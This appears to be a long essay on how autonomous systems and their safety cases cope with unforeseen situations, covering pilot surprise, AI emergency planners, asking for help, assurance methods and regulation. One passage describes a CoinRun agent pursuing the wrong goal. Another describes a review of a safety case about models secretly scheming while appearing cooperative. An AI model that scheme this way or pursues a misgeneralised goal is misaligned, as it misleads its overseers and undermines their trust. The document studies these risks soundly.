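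Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, briefed 20 airline pilots on recovering from stalls and had them practice, then gave them the same simulated stall twice. In one run, the pilots knew a stall was coming. In the other, the researchers had led them to believe the session had moved on to illusions of balance. As the stall began, the researchers asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale placed away from the flight displays. The order of the two runs varied between pilots.

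| | Stall expected | Stall by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

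Every pilot recovered, and on average they lost only 185 feet more altitude when surprised. Some of the delay probably came from looking away from the displays. Landman and colleagues also accept that the practice was too short to make the pilots fully proficient, and that more thorough training might protect them. Still, no pilot followed the procedure better when surprised than when warned, and 14 of the 20 did not begin with the most important step. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* similarly reports that less than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the procedure from their briefing in a surprise stall.

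These pilots had practised the emergencies that surprised them. Whether skill carries over to a new emergency seems to depend on the kind of practice. At Delft University of Technology, 20 other airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten knew what would fail and practised each failure in blocks. The other ten faced the same failures in a mixed order, with less warning and changes in the wind and timing. Both groups then faced a new combination, in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect.

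Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the other ten did, and four lost control in the air. But the varied group had no clear advantage in handling an unrelated surprise, a faulty airspeed reading. Varied practice had apparently taught the pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, which they could apply to a new combination of faults, but had not made them better at handling surprises in general.

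### Skill without the right aim

A learned system can stay skilful in an unfamiliar situation but pursue the wrong goal, whereas the surprised pilots knew their goal and had trouble achieving it. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

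They called this goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had produced the same behaviour throughout training, so no one could tell from high scores which of the two the agent had learned. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. That remedy requires someone to notice that the coin's position might matter, and an engineer listing hazards faces the same difficulty.

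The result is old, and CoinRun is far simpler than the tasks that current AI models perform, but it still clearly shows that competence in a new situation is not evidence that a system has the right goal. A robot that gets stuck when something unexpected happens may do less harm than one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

### Language models as emergency planners

More recent systems draw on much broader knowledge in unforeseen situations. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, may recognise that a certain flag means divers are in the water, even if a boat's designers never considered divers. Researchers have begun to use such models to choose a fallback that suits the situation.

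Kim Alexander Christensen and colleagues tested this for autonomous boats in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025). Their software first works out several short routes over open water. A foundation model then uses the camera image to pick one of them or tell the boat to hold its position, and a human operator can overrule it at any time. Because the model can only choose from routes that other software has checked, a bad choice cannot send the boat into a pier. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in less than ten seconds recognised most of what slower models did, and in scenes with a fire, the chosen routes took the boat further from the danger.

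Ten seconds is acceptable in a harbour but not on a fast road. A boat moving at 2 m/s covers 20 metres in that time, while a car at 20 m/s covers 200, four times the distance it needed to stop in the earlier example. FORTRESS, a system Milan Ganai and colleagues presented in 2025, therefore does the slow reasoning in advance. While a drone is flying normally, a model lists what might go wrong and where the drone could safely go. If a monitor raises an alarm, faster software plans a path to one of those places, avoiding areas the model would classify as dangerous. In simulation and on a real drone, this worked better than querying a slow model during the emergency. However, the model still has to predict the type of failure. FORTRESS in effect writes a new hazard list for each scene, which should fit better than one written at the design stage but may still be incomplete.

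When a self-driving car loses part of its view, current designs usually make it stop. *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense* (2025) describes a system in which a language model instead infers what might be hidden and adjusts the car's driving to allow for it. This improved performance in a driving simulator, which is weak evidence of how it would handle real surprises.

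General knowledge does not guarantee practical competence either. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner during simple office errands, such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. In one run, the robot's battery was low and it could not dock with its charger. The model wrote pages of melodramatic text and did not solve the problem. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 40% is out of date, but the charging failure is still a reason to test how a model behaves when its equipment breaks, as well as how it handles the task.

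### Asking for help

An unsure system can also ask someone who knows better. If it asks too rarely, it may make a mistake that nobody can undo, but a system that asks about everything is hardly autonomous. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied this trade-off mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025).

Most learning algorithms improve by trying different actions and seeing what happens, which is unacceptable if one bad action ends in catastrophe. In the new setting, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the system tries to maximise the product of these probabilities:

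P(no catastrophe in T steps) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks accumulate quickly over many steps. If every step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the system has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. Before any step, the system can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do.

The first result is discouraging. In general, a system must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues then show that a system can do much better under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods when mistakes do no lasting damage. The second is that advice carries over between similar situations, so that using the mentor's answer from one situation in another adds a risk of at most

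L × (distance between the two situations)

where L is a constant. Roughly speaking, the system acts alone when the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, and asks when no similar example exists. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps at which it asks falls towards zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, the system would ask 1,000 times in its first million steps but only 10,000 times in its first 100 million. A second paper from the same group, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to systems whose actions affect the situations they meet later.

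The similarity assumption is the hardest to justify in practice. Like the distance-based scores that detect unfamiliar images, it requires a measure of distance that reflects danger. Black ice may look almost the same as a wet road to a camera, but the right speed is different. The mentor also has to be available and competent, unlike the remote worker who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

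Another limit appears when many systems share the same mentors. Even if each car is guaranteed to ask rarely, a thousand cars can still ask in the same ten minutes. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten remote workers who each take a minute to answer a request, so that together they can handle 600 an hour. On a normal day, each car asks once every four hours, which makes 250 requests an hour. Then a power cut puts the traffic lights out. Each moving car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks at one in five of them, or 2.4 times an hour. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour, but each car stops while it waits for an answer. The queue grows until 750 cars are stopped in the street and the 250 still moving send only the 600 requests an hour that the workers can answer.

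Hiring 30 more workers would solve this, but using one answer for many cars is cheaper. If a supervisor confirms once that the signals are out across a district and that cars should treat them as four-way stops, most of the requests become unnecessary. Waymo plans to do something similar by sending information about outages to its whole fleet. A wrong answer would also reach every car, so the company should check a fleet-wide instruction more carefully than advice to a single vehicle.

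### Choosing between stopping, asking and improvising

The choice depends mainly on how much time is available, whether a mistake can be undone and how much harm comes from doing nothing. The cases above differ on all three:

| Situation | Time available | Worst mistake | Harm from doing nothing | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car has hit something it cannot identify | Minutes | Driving over a person | A blocked lane | Stay still and call someone |
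| One car reaches a dark signal | Minutes | A collision | A short delay | Ask if unsure |
| Hundreds of cars reach dark signals | Minutes | A collision | Blocked emergency vehicles | Follow the four-way-stop rule or park off the road |
| A damaged aircraft is still controllable | Until fuel runs low | Loss of control | Little at first | Circle, investigate, then land |
| An aircraft loses its airspeed readings | Seconds | A stall | Little if it is flying steadily | Keep the nose angle and power steady |

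When time is short, a simple action known by heart can work better than improvisation, as it would have for the Air France pilots, who had only seconds. People and slow AI models improvise best when something else keeps the system safe while they think, as the autopilot did on Qantas 32. Designers can therefore make improvisation safer by providing a safe way to wait, even in machines that cannot stop.

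The harm from doing nothing often grows with time, so a system that was right to stop may still stay stopped too long. Suppose that a robotaxi at a traffic light that has lost power has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 million crash if it crosses without confirmation, and that confirmation would remove the risk. The expected cost of crossing at once is $10. If the waiting car delays other people at a cost of $5 a minute, it should wait up to two minutes for an answer. If the streets are already jammed and each minute costs $50, it should wait at most 12 seconds.

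An AI agent that works on files faces the same choice, usually with more time. If it is unsure whether a record is still needed, it can leave the record alone and ask, because a delay of a few hours rarely matters and a deletion may be permanent. Stopping is less safe if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, because a patient's notes might be split between the two systems. Its designers can plan for this by keeping the old system running until the move is complete, so the agent can stop at any point without leaving doctors short of information.

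## What evidence should be enough for approval?

A company that wants to put an autonomous machine on the street has to persuade somebody, usually a regulator, that the machine is safe enough. In many industries, companies do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case to be approved.

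### A safety case for a delivery robot

Suppose that a company wants to run delivery robots that cross roads in one city. One branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robots obstruct fewer than one in 1,000 of the emergency vehicles they meet |
| Argument | A robot that hears a siren in time and leaves the road at once will not be in the way |
| Assumption | Emergency vehicles in a hurry sound their sirens |
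| Evidence | 3,000 test crossings with a siren approaching, and no obstruction |
| Defeater | Ambulance drivers often switch the siren off at night |
| Operating indicator | Three or more obstructions in a block of 1,000 encounters reopen the claim |

Suppose a company tests robots that detect ambulances by their sirens. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This claim assumes that ambulances sound their sirens. If some ambulances use only flashing lights at night, the claim fails at night, however good the trials were. A specific doubt like this, which would undermine a claim if it were true, is called a defeater. The company could teach the robots to recognise flashing lights and test them again, keep them off the roads after dark, or show from ambulance records that silent runs are rare.

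The indicator is meant to catch problems that nobody raised as doubts. One obstruction is weak evidence against the claim, which allows for a few. A block of 1,000 encounters has about an 8% chance of containing three or more obstructions if the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, and about an 88% chance if it is five in 1,000. The company should count encounters by comparing the robots' positions with the emergency services' own vehicle records, because relying on the robots to report sirens would miss encounters in which they failed to detect one.

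### UL 4600

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover without prescribing any technology. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, describes it as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. The prompts include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Developers can skip the ones that don't apply to their vehicle.

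These prompts are another list, though a long one. The scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes them as non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add their own. UL 4600 therefore also requires safety performance indicators, like the one for the delivery robot. Koopman and Aaron Kane's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the company has to find out what was missing from its argument.

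A claim in a safety case can be false even when its indicator looks fine. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) looked for ways a set of indicators could fail. A large safety case has too many claims to measure them all, and a warning may come too late to act on. UL 4600 requires developers to use leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fallback, as well as lagging ones, such as crashes. Ratiu and colleagues also propose a check that reports any loss that occurred without a warning from a lower-level indicator. The check cannot prevent that loss, but it shows that the set of indicators is incomplete.

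A regulator should know who has checked the safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard requires an independent assessor but not an external one, and the company need not show the case to anyone outside the company. Even a good safety case is weak grounds for public trust if only employees have read it.

### The York guidance

Researchers at the University of York have published two linked methods. One of them, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers whole systems. It splits the top claim into two: that the system is safe enough inside its defined operating context, and that it remains safe enough outside it. To support the second claim, developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions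 and has a strategy for minimising risk while outside it. They must also argue separately that their list of hazardous scenarios is good enough.

This improves on a safety case that stops at the edge of the operational design domain, and it helps most when the system can detect that edge. A delivery robot can detect that it has left the mapped streets, but that check would not flag a silent ambulance at night, which is inside the robot's domain.

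The other method, AMLAS, covers a single learned component, such as the part that recognises road signs. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) accept in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that test data will rarely cover everything a real system meets. They want developers to add deliberately difficult cases, such as fog combined with low light, and to log the assumptions on which safe deployment depends. Once the component is in use, they want developers to monitor its performance and whether the original requirements still make sense.

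An AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer shows why the second kind of monitoring matters. During deployment, its developers found hazardous conditions they had not identified during design. In one, the system correctly flagged a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. A monitor that checked only whether each diagnosis was right would have recorded this one as correct.

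### Assurance 2.0

A typical safety case lists the hazards, shows that the design deals with each one and concludes that the system is safe. That conclusion follows only if the list is complete, so in *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want completeness stated as a claim that needs its own evidence. Until the team has that evidence, it can enter a placeholder meaning "something missing here", which stays visible to every reviewer.

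They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they recommend compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

One claim is that the delivery robots give way to ambulances at night, when many ambulances run without sirens. A robot that ignores flashing lights is as likely to pass the siren trials as one that responds to the lights, so the 3,000 trials score zero for this claim. Suppose the company adds night trials with lights alone, which a good robot would pass with a probability of 0.9 and a bad one with a probability of 0.1. Those trials would score 0.8, the difference between the two probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgements, but asking whether a bad robot would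 pass too is useful even without numbers.

The team then searches for defeaters as systematically as analysts search for hazards. A second team may write a countercase to argue that the system is unsafe, and one strong defeater is enough for the countercase to succeed. The team must refute each defeater, or else change the system or the argument. Some doubts will remain, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that someone has to accept them explicitly before the case is complete.

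The share of doubts resolved is a poor guide to how thoroughly a team searched for them. The same paper describes one proposed measure, the number of doubts ("defeaters") resolved out of the number found. A team that found 20 and resolved 18 would score 90%, while a team that searched less carefully, found three and resolved them all would score 100%.

Confidence in a safety case also falls as the case depends on more claims. If it depends on 20 independent claims and the team is 95% confident in each, the team can be only 36% confident that all 20 are true. At 99% confidence in each, that figure is 82%.

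Bloomfield and Rushby require the team to be sure, before it stops, that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They write that a case fails this test when there may be doubts nobody knows about. No system in an open environment could pass if the test were applied literally, so the method is more convincing as a way to find doubts than as a threshold for approval.

### Updating the case from operation

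A safety case written before release starts to go out of date as soon as the system is in use. Hodge and colleagues argue that developers should maintain it throughout the system's life and log any evidence that would invalidate it. But operating data cover some conditions much better than others. A car may collect thousands of hours of data in sunshine and only a few minutes in fog, so its average performance is a poor measure of how it handles fog.

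Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each situation. Their method works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy, night".
2. For each situation, they state how reliable they believe a component to be and how uncertain they are.
3. Each success or failure in operation updates the record for the situation in which it happened. If the car is only 80% sure that it is raining, 0.8 of a failure goes to the rainy record and 0.2 to the dry one.
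4. The method weights the records by how often each situation occurs and combines them into one overall figure.

The component can run in shadow mode during this time, which means that it processes real data but controls nothing.

With a neutral starting belief, the estimated success rate after r successes in n attempts is (r + 1)/(n + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(n + 2). The researchers first checked the method on 5,000 simulated cycles with known failure rates, and it recovered those rates. They then applied it to a neural network that detects people in photographs taken from cars:

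| Conditions | People in the images | Detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

An engineer who saw only the first row would be very confident of a figure that is badly wrong in fog. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy result mainly as a sign that more testing is needed. It also suggests that the detector's true rate in fog is below 65%, because a detector with that rate would almost never find as few as 5 of 22 people unless most of the 22 appeared in the same few difficult images. The company would have good reason to keep the car out of fog at dawn while it collects more data.

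The study used a labelled collection of images, so it doesn't show how well the method works in live operation, where the car has to judge the weather itself. When the researchers deliberately labelled clear-day results as fog, the foggy estimate rose, and it rose fastest because there were few real observations to dilute the error. Covering every combination of the 30 yes-or-no road conditions from earlier would also need about a billion records, nearly all of them empty. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a condition nobody has named has no record at all. CUBICS can therefore correct a safety case's claims about fog, but it can't add a condition that the safety case's writers never thought of, such as the silent ambulance.

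### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Consultants and contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft to guard against this kind of event.

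Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the document "missed the key dangers" and was the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. That assumption was a crude version of the argument from operating experience. It also didn't account for changed conditions. The fleet was ageing, and the air force was flying it harder, including in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to a speech in Judiciary of England and Wales' *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*.

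Leveson considers Nimrod typical. By the time most companies assess safety, they have finished the design and cannot afford to change it, so everyone involved is under pressure not to find a serious problem. The assessors set out to show that the system is safe, and people who look for confirmation usually find it. Leveson has also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison proves little by itself, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous however it is regulated.

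Her alternative begins during design. She argues that most accidents follow a change that makes one of the designers' assumptions false. The hazard analysis should therefore record those assumptions, and the company should choose indicators that show when one is failing. Before the Moerdijk explosion, such an indicator would have been any change in the composition of the catalyst. For the delivery robot, it would be the share of ambulance runs without a siren. If that share rises from 2% to 20% after residents complain about noise, the company can act before a robot blocks anyone.

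This kind of indicator gives an earlier warning than a count of obstructions, but a company can only monitor an assumption it knows it is making. A count of obstructions would also reveal a robot that stops in front of fire engines for a reason nobody has considered. Using both is better than using either alone, and UL 4600's leading indicators can already include Leveson's kind.

### The defenders' reply

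Habli and colleagues at York deny that companies only ever write safety cases at the end. They say the researchers behind modern safety cases insisted from the start on developing them alongside the design. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, consisting mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. But hardly anyone has measured whether other safety activities work either, so they think researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives.

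Bloomfield and Rushby's countercases respond directly to the bias that Leveson describes. The Nimrod inquiry also recommended changing safety cases rather than abandoning them. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, it proposed "Risk Cases" that would be short, easy to understand and written in-house.

Nimrod is strong evidence that a bad safety case can do harm, because it wasted a chance to find the danger and reassured people who should have been worried. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because people who already believed the aircraft was safe would probably have done a careless STPA too. Whatever the method, the job of finding problems should go to someone who doesn't benefit from missing them.

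### What authorities require

Regulators differ in when they want to see the safety argument. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after it finds a defect, whereas European authorities approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane until they signal the driver to take over. It forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The UN's vehicle regulators have since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving that combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service.

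Aviation regulators are moving more slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works with a human crew. Under it, applicants define the operational design domain, justify their training data, and decide what to record in flight to keep reassessing safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before release from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It is a plan for developing approval methods rather than a set of requirements.

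The EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups. Developers must also analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and monitor their systems after sale. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own laws. The Act's duties were originally due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

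Both the UN regulation and the AI Act make the developer's duty depend partly on what was foreseeable. The dispute over whether anyone could have foreseen Fukushima or the Tempe crash therefore also affects who is legally responsible for the next unexpected accident. A duty of resilience is more useful for unforeseen situations because it applies whatever the cause, but a requirement to be "as resilient as possible" doesn't give an inspector a number to check.

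### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Google DeepMind and other AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most advanced models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced them too, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Safety cases were designed for machines with a stated job in a stated environment. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) already asks whether the usual definition, which refers to a "given operating environment", still works for driverless cars. A general-purpose model has no such environment because its users decide what to do with it.

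*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of an early safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They found that the case did not make clear which decision it was meant to support, did not describe the model or its surroundings in enough detail, and contained limited hazard analysis. The test results only weakly confirmed the claims, and so many defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) were unresolved that the reviewers could not judge the remaining risk. Their verdict is harsher than the document deserved, because they held it to the standard for a deployment decision and DeepMind had written it for research. But it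 fairly describes how much work remains before such a case could support deployment.

How credible a safety case can be depends partly on the model's job. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to an AI coding agent that might scheme and to a future superintelligence. The ways the coding agent could do harm are comparatively easy to list and block, but those of the superintelligence are much harder to list because it does not exist yet. A developer can therefore make a more credible case for a model with limited access and a defined task than for the same model with unrestricted internet access.

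### Burden of proof and monitoring after release

Defenders of these approaches disagree about who has to prove what. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer has to answer any credible doubt (a "defeater") that someone raises. A company under commercial pressure will prefer the opposite rule, that a doubt counts only once a critic has shown it to be real. TEPCO roughly followed this rule with the 2008 tsunami estimate when it waited for a better model of the earthquake. But under the Assurance 2.0 rule, a critic can keep a useful system off the road indefinitely by inventing new doubts. Somebody has to decide which doubts are credible, and that person should not work for the developer.

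The evidence required should also depend on how much harm the system could do. A company that has limited its robots to walking pace and 20 kg can reasonably ask for approval while doubts remain, but a reactor operator cannot.

The other disagreement is over whether monitoring after release can replace evidence gathered beforehand. Supporters point out that no test before release can settle some doubts about the outside world. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise suggests monitoring in operation to manage doubts about the environment. Opponents reply that this tests the system on the public, and that a repair may not fix the problem, as with Waymo's school-bus recall.

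The sooner monitoring would reveal a problem, the better it can substitute for evidence gathered before approval. Suppose the company starts with 20 delivery robots, each of which meets one emergency vehicle a week. If they obstruct one vehicle in 20, the third obstruction will come after about three weeks, and the company can then withdraw the robots. If they obstruct one in 500, twice the rate the company claimed, the third will come after about 75 weeks. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for prior evidence about frequent, minor failures. For a rare, deadly failure, the first breach of the indicator may be the accident the regulator wanted to prevent, so the company has to provide the evidence before approval or design the system to make the accident survivable.
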